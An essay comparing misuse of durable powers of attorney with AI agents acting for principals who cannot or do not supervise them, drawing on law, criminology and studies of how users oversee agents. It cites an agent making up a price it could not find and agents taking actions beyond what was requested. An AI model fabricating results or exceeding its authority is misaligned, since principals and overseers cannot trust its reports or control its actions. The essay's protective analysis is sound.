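# What power-of-attorney abuse predicts for AI agents whose principals do not supervise them

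## Powers of attorney, their misuse, and AI agents that act unsupervised

A power of attorney is a written document in which one person, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on their behalf, for example by running a bank account or selling a house. A durable power of attorney stays in force after the principal loses the mental capacity to manage their own affairs. Many Americans use one to prepare for old age because it costs little and avoids going to court. But it also lets the agent control the principal's money when the principal can no longer check how it is spent, and some agents take it for themselves.

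An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as payments, messages or bookings on a principal's behalf. It can hold similar authority over the affairs of an unsupervising principal, meaning someone who cannot check its work, does not check it, or could not judge the results of a check. Some fifty years of experience with durable powers of attorney may help predict what goes wrong in that arrangement. How much it helps depends on why human agents misuse their authority and whether AI agents would misuse theirs for the same reasons.

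### Authority and loyalty

When an agent deals with a bank or a shop, the deal binds the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal infrastructure for AI systems, gives the usual definition of agency as one person's capacity to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. If a daughter signs a care-home contract as her father's agent, he owes the fees.

How far an agent can bind a principal depends on the agent's authority. Express authority covers what the principal has spelled out. No principal can list every step in advance, so agents also have implied authority, which Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), describe as authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. An agent told to keep a house in repair can presumably hire a plumber. Ostensible authority arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a third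 party to reasonably believe that the agent has permission, and it can bind a principal who never gave that permission.

An agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which requires everything the agent does in the role to be for the principal's benefit, and a duty of care, which requires competence. Boxx, in *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships* (2001), compared agents with other fiduciaries, people who must put someone else's interests ahead of their own in some matter. She found that the duties grow stricter as the fiduciary's independence grows. A trustee, who manages property under the terms of a trust and takes no orders from the people who benefit, owes the strictest loyalty. An agent takes instructions from a principal who can end the arrangement at any time, so the agent's duty of loyalty is somewhat less strict. Courts could accept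 the lighter standard because they presumed that the principal was watching.

### How authority came to outlast capacity

Under judge-made common law, an agent's authority ended when the principal died or became incapacitated. Boxx explains that this rule followed from the assumptions that the agent acts at the principal's direction and that the principal can dismiss the agent at will. A principal with advanced dementia can neither direct nor dismiss an agent. In 1839, a New Hampshire court was already treating a principal's insanity as a revocation of the agent's authority.

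The rule protected principals from agents nobody controlled, but it also made the power of attorney useless to anyone planning for dementia. The main alternative was guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to manage an incapacitated person's affairs. Boxx calls it cumbersome, intrusive and expensive. A trust suited people with substantial assets. A joint bank account covered only the money in it, which usually passed to the other holder at death, whatever the will said.

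In 1954 Virginia's legislature broke with the common law by letting an agent's authority survive the principal's incapacity if the document said so. Few people outside Virginia took notice until studies in the late 1950s and early 1960s found that state laws offered mentally incapacitated adults few workable ways to have their finances managed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts statutes for states to adopt, responded in 1964 with a cautious model act for people of small means. The principal had to sign the document before a judge, list the income and property it would cover, and file it with the court clerk. The power lapsed if the value of the property rose above a ceiling, which most adopting states set between $3,000 and $60,000. The commissioners could not agree on how strictly to hold agents to account, because some expected the typical agent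 to be an unpaid relative who deserved leniency.

Only five states adopted that act. Durable powers spread instead through the Uniform Probate Code of 1969, a much larger model statute. Its drafters copied Virginia's brief provision and left out the judge, the filing and the ceiling. The code required only that the document include a sentence such as "This power of attorney shall not be affected by disability of the principal." All fifty states had authorized durable powers by 1983.

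The 1964 act's drafters wrote in their comments that a durable power over unlimited property would need extensive safeguards, and that the expense would defeat the purpose. The Uniform Probate Code then allowed such powers without the safeguards. Its official comments give no reason for preferring the Virginia form, though Boxx notes that a separate committee wrote the code and that its general aim was to spare families formal court proceedings.

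### Agents without a supervisor

Durable power of attorney statutes created a fiduciary whom almost nobody oversees. A trustee has to account to the beneficiaries, who can sue. A guardian answers to a court, and an executor to a court and the heirs. The holder of a durable power answers only to the principal, and the power matters most once the principal can no longer supervise the holder. In Boxx's reading, the statutes removed the supervision that agency had relied on and mostly did not replace it.

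The lack of supervision is largely deliberate. Whitton, in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship* (2007), describes the relationship as intentionally private, kept away from the courts and from relatives who might inherit. The justification is that an adult with full capacity is entitled to choose someone to trust without a public inventory of her property or a hearing on her mental state. Convenience is another reason. According to Keilitz, Hannaford-Agor and Hann, in *Addressing Power of Attorney Abuse*, a study for the National Center for State Courts, a power generally needs only a signature and a notary, and many states put a standard form online for free. They conclude that the qualities that make the device attractive also make it "ripe for abuse."

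Restoring supervision is difficult. A state could require agents to file accounts with a court once the principal becomes incapacitated. Whitton objects that the court could not evaluate the accounts without a full inventory of the property at the start, and that a dishonest agent could simply not file. Whitton also objects that somebody would have to establish the incapacity, often in the very proceeding that the family had signed the power to avoid. Boxx adds that thorough monitoring would in effect turn the power into a guardianship. Some states have since added safeguards, but most have tried to keep powers of attorney inexpensive.

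Court supervision does not always prevent abuse either. In August 2026 a federal jury convicted a Maryland woman whom a court had appointed co-guardian of her grandmother. She and her father had diverted more than $21,000 in Social Security benefits and over $100,000 from the grandmother's bank accounts, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *Maryland Woman Found Guilty of Financial Exploitation of an Elderly Incapacitated Victim* (2026).

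The principal's remaining protection is the agent's duty, which Boxx sees as the law's substitute for supervision. Legislators and judges accept that nobody will be watching and attach heavy consequences to disloyalty. An agent who profits from a breach must hand over the profit, and once there are signs of self-dealing, the agent must show that the transaction was fair. Some states add prison or the loss of an inheritance. These measures depend on somebody discovering the breach and on the agent having something to lose.

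In an Oregon case that followed the usual sequence, a woman and her daughter entered into a "springing" power of attorney in January 2012. Such a power takes effect only on a later event, typically incapacity. By 2020 the mother had dementia and could not look after her affairs. That year, a jury found, the daughter stole over $400,000 from her. By February 2021 the daughter had spent $325,000 of it, with no sign that any had gone to her mother's needs as the power required. The Multnomah County District Attorney (2023) announced a prison sentence of 29 months. Whitton points out that springing powers in general are odd because the principal gives the agent access only once she can no longer watch how the agent uses it.

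Most people who hold a power of attorney do not abuse it. Boxx calls abuse rare, and most lawyers in the surveys that Whitton reviews had the same impression. But nobody keeps a national count, and the lawyers knew only about the cases that had reached them.

It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has done wrong. While the principal is competent, the agent should follow her instructions, even foolish ones. Once she is incapacitated, the standard is uncertain. Boxx imagines a principal who always liked speculative investments and asks whether her agent should then keep them, as she would have wanted, or move the money somewhere safer, which might serve her interests better. State laws differ on this. A workable definition of misuse is the use of delegated authority, with or without dishonest intent, against the principal's known wishes or, where these are unknown, against her interests.

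### An AI agent with standing authority

Suppose an 82-year-old woman with a failing memory has an AI agent that pays her bills, does her shopping and moves money between her checking and savings accounts. She gave it access when she could still follow a bank statement, and told it to keep the household running and not to bother her with small things. The agent has standing authority, meaning that nobody has to approve each payment. She now sometimes opens a statement and puts it down because she can't follow it.

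The traditional terms of agency law fit her situation fairly well. She has given express authority to pay the electricity bill. She may also have given implied authority to replace the refrigerator, or to move half of her savings into an account with better interest and a penalty for early withdrawal, depending on what an agent could reasonably understand from a vague instruction. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, reports three difficulties that the legal scholar Noam Kolt sees in applying agency law to AI agents. It is hard to establish what an AI agent knows, and so what it ought to have disclosed; the limits of its discretion are unclear; and it may fail to act in the principal's best interest. Scholars also disagree about the legal status of AI agents. One proposal would amend the law to recognize programs as agents, and another would give AI systems legal duties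 without making them legal persons. The woman faces much the same risk under either proposal, because the software can spend her money and she cannot follow what it spends.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns the duties of an agent into tests. AI agents bargain on behalf of a user, and the benchmark checks the record of each negotiation for breaches. An agent breaches loyalty if it accepts terms worse than the user's limit, authority if it takes a binding step beyond its permission without asking, and confidentiality if it reveals the user's limit. It succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome without any breach. The benchmark also reports how often agents reach a deal, but does not treat that figure as a measure of any duty. The woman of 82 mostly has this weaker kind of evidence. She can see that the lights work and there is food in the kitchen, but she cannot tell from this whether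 the agent overpaid, renewed a subscription she had wanted to cancel, or shared her financial details with a seller. Someone who knows what she wanted would have to read the record to find out, a check that is built into the benchmark.

Her arrangement is less safe than a power of attorney in two ways. The first is how authority ends. Under the common law, an ordinary agency ended when the principal lost capacity, and the Uniform Probate Code let it continue only if the principal had chosen the words that made it durable. A saved password or payment permission works regardless of her mental state. If a court treated her instructions as an ordinary agency, the AI agent might lose its legal authority but keep its access to her accounts. No particular day would mark the change, because capacity usually fades gradually, as Boxx observes of human principals. A human agent who visits may at least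 notice the decline.

The other difference is how the duty of loyalty is enforced. A daughter who steals can lose her inheritance or go to prison. An AI agent has no money to repay and no liberty to lose, so the penalties meant to make up for the missing supervisor have to fall on someone else. The obvious candidate is the provider, the company that trains the agent's model or runs the agent as a service. Whether penalizing the provider would protect the principal just as well depends on how much the provider controls what the agent does in the principal's accounts.

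### Which lessons carry over

Some causes of misuse come from how the delegation is set up. The agent controls the money, the principal cannot check, and nobody else sees the statements. Lessons based on these causes apply to AI agents too, because the causes don't depend on who or what the agent is. Other causes are human motives, such as debt, resentment toward a sibling, or the feeling that the money will soon be one's own anyway. Whether lessons based on those motives apply is doubtful until there is evidence that AI agents have such a motive, or something that works like one.

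Routine activities theory, from criminology, separates the inclination to commit a crime from the opportunity to do so. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed it in 1979 to explain why crime in the United States had risen during years when incomes and employment were improving. They argued that a theft or an assault requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to be in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian present. Crime can therefore rise without any change in how many people are inclined to commit it. For example, more Americans were spending the day away from home, which left more houses empty. A "guardian" in this theory is anyone whose presence would discourage or stop the offense, such as a neighbor, and not a guardian appointed by a court.

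Applied to a durable power of attorney, the theory separates motive from the structure of the delegation. The target is the principal's property, which the agent can already access. The principal is the capable guardian until she loses capacity. After that, the guardian can only be an outsider (someone other than the principal or agent who may notice misuse, such as a relative, a bank or a care home) or a monitor appointed to check the agent in her place.

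WPXI, a television station, reported a Pennsylvania case in which a daughter with power of attorney gambled on her phone with money meant for her mother's care. The mother, who was 93, was not in a position to catch the unpaid bills, and the nursing home removed her. Only part of this case applies to AI agents. There is little reason to expect software to have the human motive to gamble, but an agent that kept charging an expired card could also leave bills unpaid and cause another resident to be removed, without any motive.

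Many findings mix the effects of access with those of human motives. Whitton cites figures suggesting that most people who financially exploit the elderly are close to the victim, usually relatives or caregivers. If this is because relatives have the passwords and the opportunity, an AI agent with the same access is in a comparable position. But the finding has little bearing on software if the cause is family grievances and expectations of inheritance. The statistic alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, so it would be a mistake to assume that it fully applies to AI agents.

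Even if misuse of durable powers is rare, that is weak evidence that AI agents would be safe without supervision, because human motives are probably a large part of the reason for the low rate among relatives. Boxx describes the typical agent as a relative who serves unpaid out of duty, affection and some wish to preserve the estate. That agent may also have to face the rest of the family. An AI agent may lack such affection, even if it also lacks the greed that leads some relatives to misuse their powers.

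Routine activities theory deals with deliberate offenses, but a careless agent can empty an account with no offender involved. The theory does allow the offender to be someone other than the agent, such as a swindler who can steer an AI agent that has access to the money. The 82-year-old woman's savings will remain a suitable target for as long as the agent can move them, so the remaining questions are whether the agent or someone else has a motive to take them, and who could act as guardian. At common law, guarding the money was the principal's own job, and how much of it she can still do depends on what she would notice and whether she would complain.

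## Judging whether the principal will watch and complain

The 82-year-old woman puts her bank statement down because she can no longer follow it. Suppose her son also has an AI agent. He could easily follow his own statements, but he never opens them. His neighbor reads every page of the tax return an AI agent prepared for him but can't tell whether it is correct. If the agents wasted their money, probably none of the three would complain, each for a different reason.

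The woman is becoming an incapacitated principal, who cannot understand or use the relevant information even when someone explains it. The son is an inattentive principal, who could check but doesn't. The neighbor has a good memory and is diligent, but he is unable to judge the work. An alert about unusual payments might be enough for the son. It would do little for the neighbor, who needs an accountant to look at the return, or for the woman, who needs someone entitled to act in her place.

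Principals do not always fit one description. OpenAI reports that some users of its coding agent approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired, or both. Principals also change. If the son has not opened a statement for ten years, his family may not notice when he can no longer read one.

### Telling which kind is present

A record of approvals is not enough to tell these principals apart, because someone who approves every request within two seconds may be bored, confused or ill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats such records as more useful. It recommends monitoring users' behavior to flag low-quality approvals, and notes that acceptance rates shift with fatigue. A principal who questions the first few requests of the day and approves the rest without question is probably tired. That inference is less certain for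 an older principal, because people with dementia also have better and worse hours.

A more direct method is to go through one real transaction with the principal. The person setting up the agent explains in plain words what it paid for, whom it paid and how much, then asks the principal to explain it back and say whether it was what they wanted. The son would spot an overcharge at once. The neighbor could say that he wants to pay no more tax than he owes, but not whether the agent had missed a deduction. If the woman cannot remember the explanation long enough to answer a question about bills she has paid for fifty years, her capacity is in doubt and she needs a proper assessment, which this conversation cannot replace.

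Inability to judge the agent's work is the easiest of these conditions to miss, because the principal may be checking that work diligently. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In some tasks, the researchers had planted a defect in the agent's code that the standard checks would not reveal. Participants made at least one extra check in 65 of 71 such tasks but found and fixed the defect in only 28. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the fault. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero, but participants had to think of that test.

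Skill helped in that experiment. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a principal's years of using an agent aren't good evidence that she can judge its work.

Capacity is harder to test because it fades for some decisions before others. The woman may still know exactly which groceries she wants when she can no longer compare two savings accounts. English safeguarding statistics, which cover reports to local councils about adults at risk of abuse, reflect this by counting a person as lacking capacity if an assessment finds that she cannot make decisions about the particular incident. But *Researching the financial abuse of individuals lacking mental capacity* (Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues, 2017) found that councils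 did not know or had not recorded the person's capacity in more than a quarter of the cases they concluded.

One advantage of a power of attorney, according to Whitton, is that the agent can take over only as much as the principal's condition requires. An AI agent with fixed permissions does not adjust like this, and the woman's instruction not to bother her with small things will mean something different once she can no longer handle large ones. The person setting up the agent could go through a transaction with her at the start, while she can still follow it, and repeat this every few months with one of similar difficulty. A drop from her earlier performance would be more informative than a single poor result, since some people have always had trouble with bank statements.

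### How people supervise AI agents

Many AI agents ask permission before they act. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers about how they handle these requests, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. 21% did so for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for requests to use the internet or connected tools. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

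Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is a reason not to rely on warnings, though it does not show that they cause carelessness.

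Those are people's own accounts of their habits. Usage data in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) show that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure is hard to interpret, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they are capable of rejecting what it proposes.

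Anthropic also ran a test that avoids this difficulty. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was using these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers might have taken more care with their own projects. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if reviewers grew tired or bored.

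Some users let agents act without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which drew on millions of interactions, found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of file problems involving agents, suggests that users do this because they may otherwise face hundreds of approval requests in a session. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reports. In 31 reports, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge it, for example by showing a command but not which files it would change.

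But the experienced users in Anthropic's study were still supervising. They interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work it does before stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. The pattern may also offer a rough way to tell trust from decline. A principal who has come to trust her agent approves more but still objects occasionally. If the woman keeps approving but stops objecting, someone should find out why. This is a guess based on software developers, and it needs testing on people like her.

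Most of these figures come from capable people doing software work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the individual actions that Anthropic sampled from its other customers' agents, and Claude Code is overwhelmingly a tool for programmers. Programmers can also spot mistakes more easily than the woman can, because bad code often fails visibly, while an overpriced insurance policy renews without any sign of a problem. But the user base is changing. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual non-developers using its coding agent has grown 137-fold since August 2025.

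*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the woman's situation. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. About a third let the agent read recent bank transactions, and a similar share let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveler can welcome something she did not ask for. The exercise took minutes and involved no real money, so it probably does not capture the fatigue of supervising an agent for months.

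Another 35 participants first wrote standing rules for spending, messages, deletions and private data. Each rule could allow a type of action, forbid it, or have the agent ask each time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Giving the woman a settings page would not make her a supervisor if she also put off every decision.

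People also miss errors when an agent runs ordinary errands. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used a web agent to work out, among other things, whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent made up a price for young visitors because it could not find one, and only three participants noticed. In a follow-up experiment, people often accepted wrong results because the steps leading to them looked reasonable.

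### Why few complaints are weak evidence of good service

When an agent harms a principal, a complaint follows only if she notices the harm and then decides to report it. The expected number of complaints is therefore

**complaints = principals × harm rate × chance of noticing × chance of complaining**

where the chance of noticing applies to principals whom the agent has harmed, and the chance of complaining to those who notice. The formula leaves out mistaken complaints.

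Suppose a provider has 10,000 principals and its agents harm 2% of them, or 200, in a year. If 60% of those principals notice and half of those who notice complain, the provider receives 60 complaints. If only 5% notice and 20% of those complain, it receives two, although the agents have done the same amount of harm. A provider that received two complaints but assumed the higher rates of noticing and complaining would conclude that its agents had harmed only about seven principals.

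So few complaints are expected that a year with none would not be surprising. If each of the 200 principals independently has a 1% chance of both noticing and complaining, the probability of no complaints is about 13%.

A fall in complaints can also mislead. Suppose the watchful principals all age and their chance of noticing harm drops from 60% to 20%. Complaints would fall from 60 to 20 a year, which would look like an improvement in the service, even though the agents still harm 200 people a year.

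The problem gets worse if harm is concentrated among the people least likely to notice it. Imagine that half of the 10,000 principals are watchful and the agents harm 1% of them, while the other half hardly check and the agents harm 3%. The total is again 200 cases. With the same chances of noticing and complaining as before, the watchful half makes 15 complaints and the other half one or two. A provider that applied the watchful group's complaint rate to everyone would estimate 55 cases and miss nearly three-quarters of the harm. One reason to expect this pattern is that an agent can keep repeating mistakes its principal never corrects.

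Few real figures exist for these chances. On financial exploitation by people, Whitton cites a national study that found victims often do not report it and the professionals they deal with are generally not trained to spot it. Dalley and colleagues add that someone without capacity may not know the abuse is happening. Surveys of victims do not supply the missing figures. One British survey of 2,111 people aged 66 and over found that 0.7% had suffered financial abuse, but it left out care home residents and people who lacked the capacity to take part.

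A principal who notices abuse may be more likely to complain if the agent is an AI than if it is a relative. A mother who knows that her daughter is stealing from her may keep quiet out of love, shame or fear of losing the daughter's care, but she has less reason to protect a piece of software.

### What the lawyer surveys can and cannot establish

The same reasoning applies to the three national surveys that Whitton reviews, in which most lawyers thought misuse of powers of attorney was rare. In 1995, 68% of respondents had no personal knowledge of any misuse, and most of the others knew of only one or two instances. In 1996, 62% estimated that misuse occurred in 1% or less of the cases where they had drafted the power or knew of it. In 2002, 53% had encountered fewer than five incidents.

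These results are consistent with misuse being rare, but also with misuse being common and mostly hidden. A lawyer who has drafted 400 powers of attorney would know of two cases if agents misused 0.5% of them and she heard about every case, or if agents misused 10% and she heard about one case in twenty. She hears about a case only if someone discovers it and then reports it to her, rather than to the police, a bank or no one.

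The 2002 result is also less reassuring than it may sound. Nearly half of the lawyers could have encountered five or more incidents, and whether five is many depends on how many powers a lawyer has handled. Whitton also points out that nobody had studied whether misuse is more common when people sign a power without a lawyer's help. Agents under those powers could behave worse without affecting the surveys much.

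The surveys count against the possibility that misuse is common and usually comes to a lawyer's attention. To work out a rate of misuse from lawyers' experience, we would also need to estimate how many cases stay hidden.

### Ratings and complaints as measures of AI agents

A company that runs AI agents can collect far more feedback than any survey of lawyers can, by counting complaints, asking for a rating after each task, and recording every approval. It may use this feedback to choose between two versions of an agent or to train the next one. Either use is risky if principals approve of work that doesn't benefit them.

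Developers have misjudged the benefit of AI tools before. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19% longer to finish their tasks. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the experiment is still evidence that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool is helping them. Wu and colleagues also cite a study in which most participants preferred working with a coding assistant, although it had improved neither their speed nor their success.

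Confidence was no better a guide in the experiment with hidden defects. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the final solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence hardly changed in the second round, after Dissanayake and colleagues had shown them how their first solutions performed. If the agent's provider had asked them for a rating at that point, they would probably have rated faulty work highly.

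Yan's participants reported a strong sense of control whichever permission system they used. But those who approved each action blocked about 60% of unrequested actions, compared with about 40% for those who wrote standing rules. A provider that relied on their ratings of control would have had no reason to prefer the system that protected them better.

Approvals are even weaker evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If a provider treats each approval as a sign that the user wanted the action, it will train its agent partly on the choices of people who had stopped reading the requests. This measurement error can occur whether or not training that rewards pleasing a grader also gives an AI agent something like a motive.

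Suppose the invented provider tests two versions of its agent, each on 10,000 principals. The first harms 200 of them in obvious ways, such as missing bills, and 30% of those harmed complain, so the provider receives 60 complaints. The second pays every bill on time but harms 400 people through poor insurance and needless fees, and only 1% of them complain. The provider releases the second version because it drew only four complaints.

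The principal may also judge an action before its harm appears. If the 82-year-old woman's agent moves half of her savings into an account with a higher interest rate, she may rate the decision highly that afternoon. Months later, she needs the money for a new roof and has to pay a penalty for early withdrawal, but by then she may not connect the penalty to the agent's decision.

Ratings are still useful for things that a principal can see and judge at the time. The woman knows whether the right groceries arrived. When principals rarely complain, each complaint deserves more attention. If only one harmed principal in a hundred complains, each valid complaint represents about a hundred cases of harm.

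A provider can also gather evidence without waiting for complaints. It could plant errors, as in the experiments with programmers and testers, to estimate how much its principals notice, provided that they had agreed to the test and the errors did them no harm. Or it could have someone who knows what each principal wanted review a random sample of accounts. At the 2% harm rate, a reviewer who caught every case would find about six in 300 accounts, while the provider's 10,000 principals, if they were unwatchful, would make two complaints in a year.

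## How misuse by human agents comes to light

A principal who has lost capacity rarely complains, so somebody else usually has to discover the misuse. In *Exploring Financial Abuse as a Feature of Family Life*, Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues describe an English case that was discovered almost by accident. The police found an elderly woman wandering at night and alerted the local council, which looked into her affairs and learned that £75,000 had gone to her family. Her daughter, who held her power of attorney, said that the mother had decided on the gift while she still had capacity. Investigators found that the daughter had signed the checks as her mother's agent.

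According to one investigator, the daughter had asked what harm the payments did if her mother did not mind and was well cared for. That attitude also helps explain why such payments stay hidden, since people outside the family had little reason to ask about the mother's money as long as she seemed comfortable.

### Why the transaction itself looks normal

A bank can in principle detect a thief's forged signature from the check, but Whitton points out that an agent usually has actual authority to make the exploitative transaction. The transaction is wrong because the agent has an undisclosed purpose or uses the property against the principal's expectations or interests.

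In one of her examples, a principal authorizes her agent to make gifts, expecting him to keep giving all the grandchildren equal amounts each year. Once she is incapacitated, he favors his own branch of the family. The bank sees a valid power of attorney and a gift that the document allows. It could recognize the breach only if it knew what the principal expected.

The abuse in her other example leaves even less visible evidence. A mother holds accounts jointly with her four children so that each will receive a share when she dies. She lets her eldest child change these arrangements in case a better interest rate becomes available or one of the children dies before her. After the mother loses capacity, the eldest uses that authority to cut out a sibling she has quarreled with. The mother loses no money, and the sibling may not find out until after the funeral.

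Outsiders therefore tend to see only the effects of misuse, such as an unpaid bill or a house suddenly for sale, and most of these also have innocent explanations. Similarly, if the 82-year-old woman's AI agent overpaid for her insurance, her bank would see only a regular customer paying an insurer.

### The Court of Protection cases

The Court of Protection makes decisions for people in England and Wales who lack mental capacity. It can revoke a lasting power of attorney, the local equivalent of a durable one. Dalley and colleagues studied its judgments to find out how agents misuse these powers and what part family relationships play.

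The findings below come from the 34 cases about property and money that the paper reports on. *Financial Exploitation*, a conference abstract by Gilhooly, Dalley and colleagues (2017), reports analyzing 63 cases, and the paper explains the difference. The court heard 63 cases between January 1 and November 9, 2015 that later appeared on a public legal website. The researchers rejected 27 of them because they concerned deprivation of liberty or medical treatment, and overlooked two. *Financial Abuse of People Lacking Mental Capacity*, the full project report by Dalley, Gilhooly and colleagues, also gives the number as 34.

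About three-quarters of the principals were women, and 79% were 70 or older. Twenty-five had dementia. Twenty-one lived in care homes, and 12 in their own homes or with family. The researchers judged that 18 of the 34 cases showed signs of financial misbehavior by an agent or by a deputy, someone the court had appointed to manage the principal's affairs.

| Who applied to the court | Cases | With signs of financial misbehavior | With a family dispute |
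|---|---|---|---|
| Public Guardian | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Family members | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Local council | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The principal alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 18 | 23 |

Only one principal applied to the court alone, and two more applied with relatives. More than half of the applications came from the Public Guardian, the official whose office registers lasting powers and investigates concerns about them. But the Public Guardian was seldom the first to notice a problem. The office usually applied after an investigation, which often began with a complaint from someone else. The study does not break down those complaints by who made them.

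The investigation stage may also explain why signs of misbehavior appeared in 13 of the Public Guardian's 18 cases but in only four of the 13 that families brought. The office could drop weak complaints before they reached a judge, whereas relatives could go to court on a suspicion, or to prevent a brother from later taking control of the money.

### What first raised suspicion

Dalley and colleagues separate behavior that is abusive in itself, such as large gifts from the principal's money to the agent, from behavior that should alert others. The most common warning sign was a failure to keep or provide accounts, which the judge noted in at least 12 cases. But this normally shows only after somebody has asked for the accounts, so it is more likely to confirm a suspicion than to start one. The same is true of mixing the principal's money with the agent's own, since few people besides the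 bank can see it.

Unpaid care-home fees come to light much earlier, because the home knows at once when it hasn't been paid. Fees were in arrears in ten of the 21 cases where the principal lived in a care home, and eight of those ten showed evidence of abuse. The agent had often also failed to give the principal a weekly allowance for personal spending, which care staff could notice too. Denzil Lush, the judge who heard 32 of the 34 cases, remarked repeatedly that these two failures tend to accompany more serious irregularities.

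In one such case, a son had let his mother's care home fees fall £29,000 behind. He had also charged her £400 a day for visiting her and acting as her agent, and had paid himself over £49,000 for time he said he spent pursuing a claim against the local health board. He argued that, as her only heir, he had no need to protect an estate that was effectively his. The care home could see the arrears, but it had no reason to know about his charges.

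All of these cases had already looked serious enough to bring to court, so we can't conclude from them that eight in ten late care bills point to abuse. Many late bills probably never lead to an investigation. Some families withhold fees while they wait to hear whether the National Health Service will pay, although Lush did not accept this as an excuse. Other agents could not manage the work. One had a full-time job and five children, two of them with special needs, and the judge told him that these were reasons to give up the role.

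The large number of care-home residents is equally hard to interpret. Agents may misuse residents' money more often, perhaps because they resent seeing an inheritance spent on fees. But a resident also has staff around her every day and a creditor who bills her every month. Someone living alone may have neither, so misuse of her money could be just as common but seldom reach a court.

Family disputes are similarly hard to interpret. Fourteen of the 18 cases with signs of misbehavior also involved a dispute between relatives. Dalley and colleagues treat hostility within the family as a source of risk. It may be one, but it may also be how the misuse was discovered, since a brother who distrusts his sister is more likely to ask where the money went. In another case, a son and daughter who were both agents had each received about £20,000 from their mother's account and regarded the money as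 their inheritance, so neither had any reason to report the other.

A sample limited to cases that came to court cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a quarrel is poor evidence of misuse, because nine of the 16 cases without signs of misbehavior also involved a quarrel.

Few problems reach this stage. Lush reported dealing with 313 safeguarding applications from the Public Guardian in 2014, and the office registered 395,000 lasting powers in the year to March 2015, or about 1,260 new powers for every application. This ratio gives an idea of how small a share of powers these judgments cover, but it is not a rate of misuse, since most of the applications presumably concerned powers from earlier years.

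### Three routes to an American court

In the United States, no single office does the work of the Public Guardian. Keilitz and colleagues interviewed 16 experts, mostly lawyers, judges and officials, about how courts there learn of power-of-attorney abuse. Most named three routes. Someone may directly challenge the power of attorney or how the agent has used it. Someone may petition for guardianship of the principal, which brings her affairs before a judge. Or someone may complain to adult protective services, the state programs that investigate abuse of vulnerable adults.

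Each of these routes begins with a person who is already worried enough to act, so the experts were describing the end of the process. They may share a similar view of it, because the researchers found them by asking each expert to recommend others. The experts also told judges what to look for in cases that are supposedly about something else.

When an elderly woman who always paid on time is being evicted or sued over a debt, and the money for her bills has disappeared, the judge should ask who controls her money. The question is more pressing if the debt is for housing, food or health care. Frequent cash withdrawals are another warning sign, because cash, unlike a check, leaves no record of where the money went. The experts were also wary of changes to the title of her property, who receives her pension or benefits, or where she lives.

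Some signs do not involve payments. An adult child may use a power of attorney to file for a parent's divorce from a supposedly unworthy spouse, either to protect the parent or to get at the money. At a hearing, someone other than the older person's lawyer may insist on speaking for her, and one expert advised judges to ask her why.

The experts thought others were better placed to notice abuse first, especially banks, home health care workers, long-term care providers and local agencies for the elderly. Of these, banks have left the most evidence.

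### What banks report

American financial institutions must file a confidential report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) when they suspect that a customer's transactions involve a crime. For banks, the duty starts at $5,000. Since 2013 the electronic form has included a box for elder financial exploitation, which covers any improper use of an older person's money by anyone. *Suspicious Activity Reports on Elder Financial Exploitation* (2019), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), was the first public analysis of these reports. It counted those filed from April 2013 to December 2017 and examined a random sample of 1,051.

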